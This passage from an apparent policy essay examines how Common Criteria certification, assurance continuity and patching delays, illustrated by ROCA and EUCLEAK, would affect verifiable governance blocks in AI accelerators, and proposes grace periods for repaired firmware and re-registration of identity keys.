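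*Chain of trust* (2024) reports that more than 10% of all certified products rely on the security functions of a dozen chips. It concludes from a model of how vulnerabilities spread that more cases like ROCA are likely. Accelerator makers could create the same problem if they all bought one certified design for their governance blocks. A flaw in that design's signing code would then affect every brand, and the verifier would have no unaffected accelerators to fall back on.

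### Maintenance and patching

Certifiers handle later changes and flaws through a process called assurance continuity. After a minor change, a vendor can submit an impact analysis and receive a maintenance update without a full new evaluation. Larger changes lead to recertification, which can reuse earlier work.

BSI recommends that sponsors review a profile as the technology and its intended environment change, and notes that technical standards are typically reviewed every five years. The 2017 certificate for the vehicle unit profile was valid for ten years. Product certificates don't automatically lapse when the profile's certificate expires, so an accelerator might keep its certificate under a profile with an outdated list of threats.

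Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates that vendors issued after someone disclosed a vulnerability in the certified product. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the guidance to tell users to keep it disabled. Such guidance would be useless for a governance block, because the holder is the user. Another took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before certification. Several vendors argued that the flaw was outside the target of evaluation, but gave their reasons only in confidential reports.

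A vendor can have a patch ready before the patch is certified. Roche began disclosing EUCLEAK to Infineon on 19 April 2024, and Infineon confirmed 14 weeks later, on 26 July, that it had a tested patch, according to SC Media. But in an undated note, NinjaLab wrote that to its knowledge the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Until it passed, customers had to either keep using a certified library with a known flaw or switch to a patched version that wasn't certified.

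A governance profile should settle this choice in advance. Under the earlier objective OE.Version, the verifier rejects reports from firmware with known flaws. If it also rejected uncertified firmware, every honest holder would be out of compliance until the laboratory finished its assessment. Janovsky and colleagues note that certification can take months or years. The profile could let the verifier accept repaired firmware for six months while the laboratory assesses it.

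The repair would also need new identity keys, since a holder might have copied the old ones before the patch arrived. The weekly key change suggested earlier wouldn't help, because a holder with a copy of the old key could sign a replacement of its own, and the verifier couldn't tell which replacement was genuine. Someone the verifier trusts would have to visit the data centre and register a new key from each accelerator.
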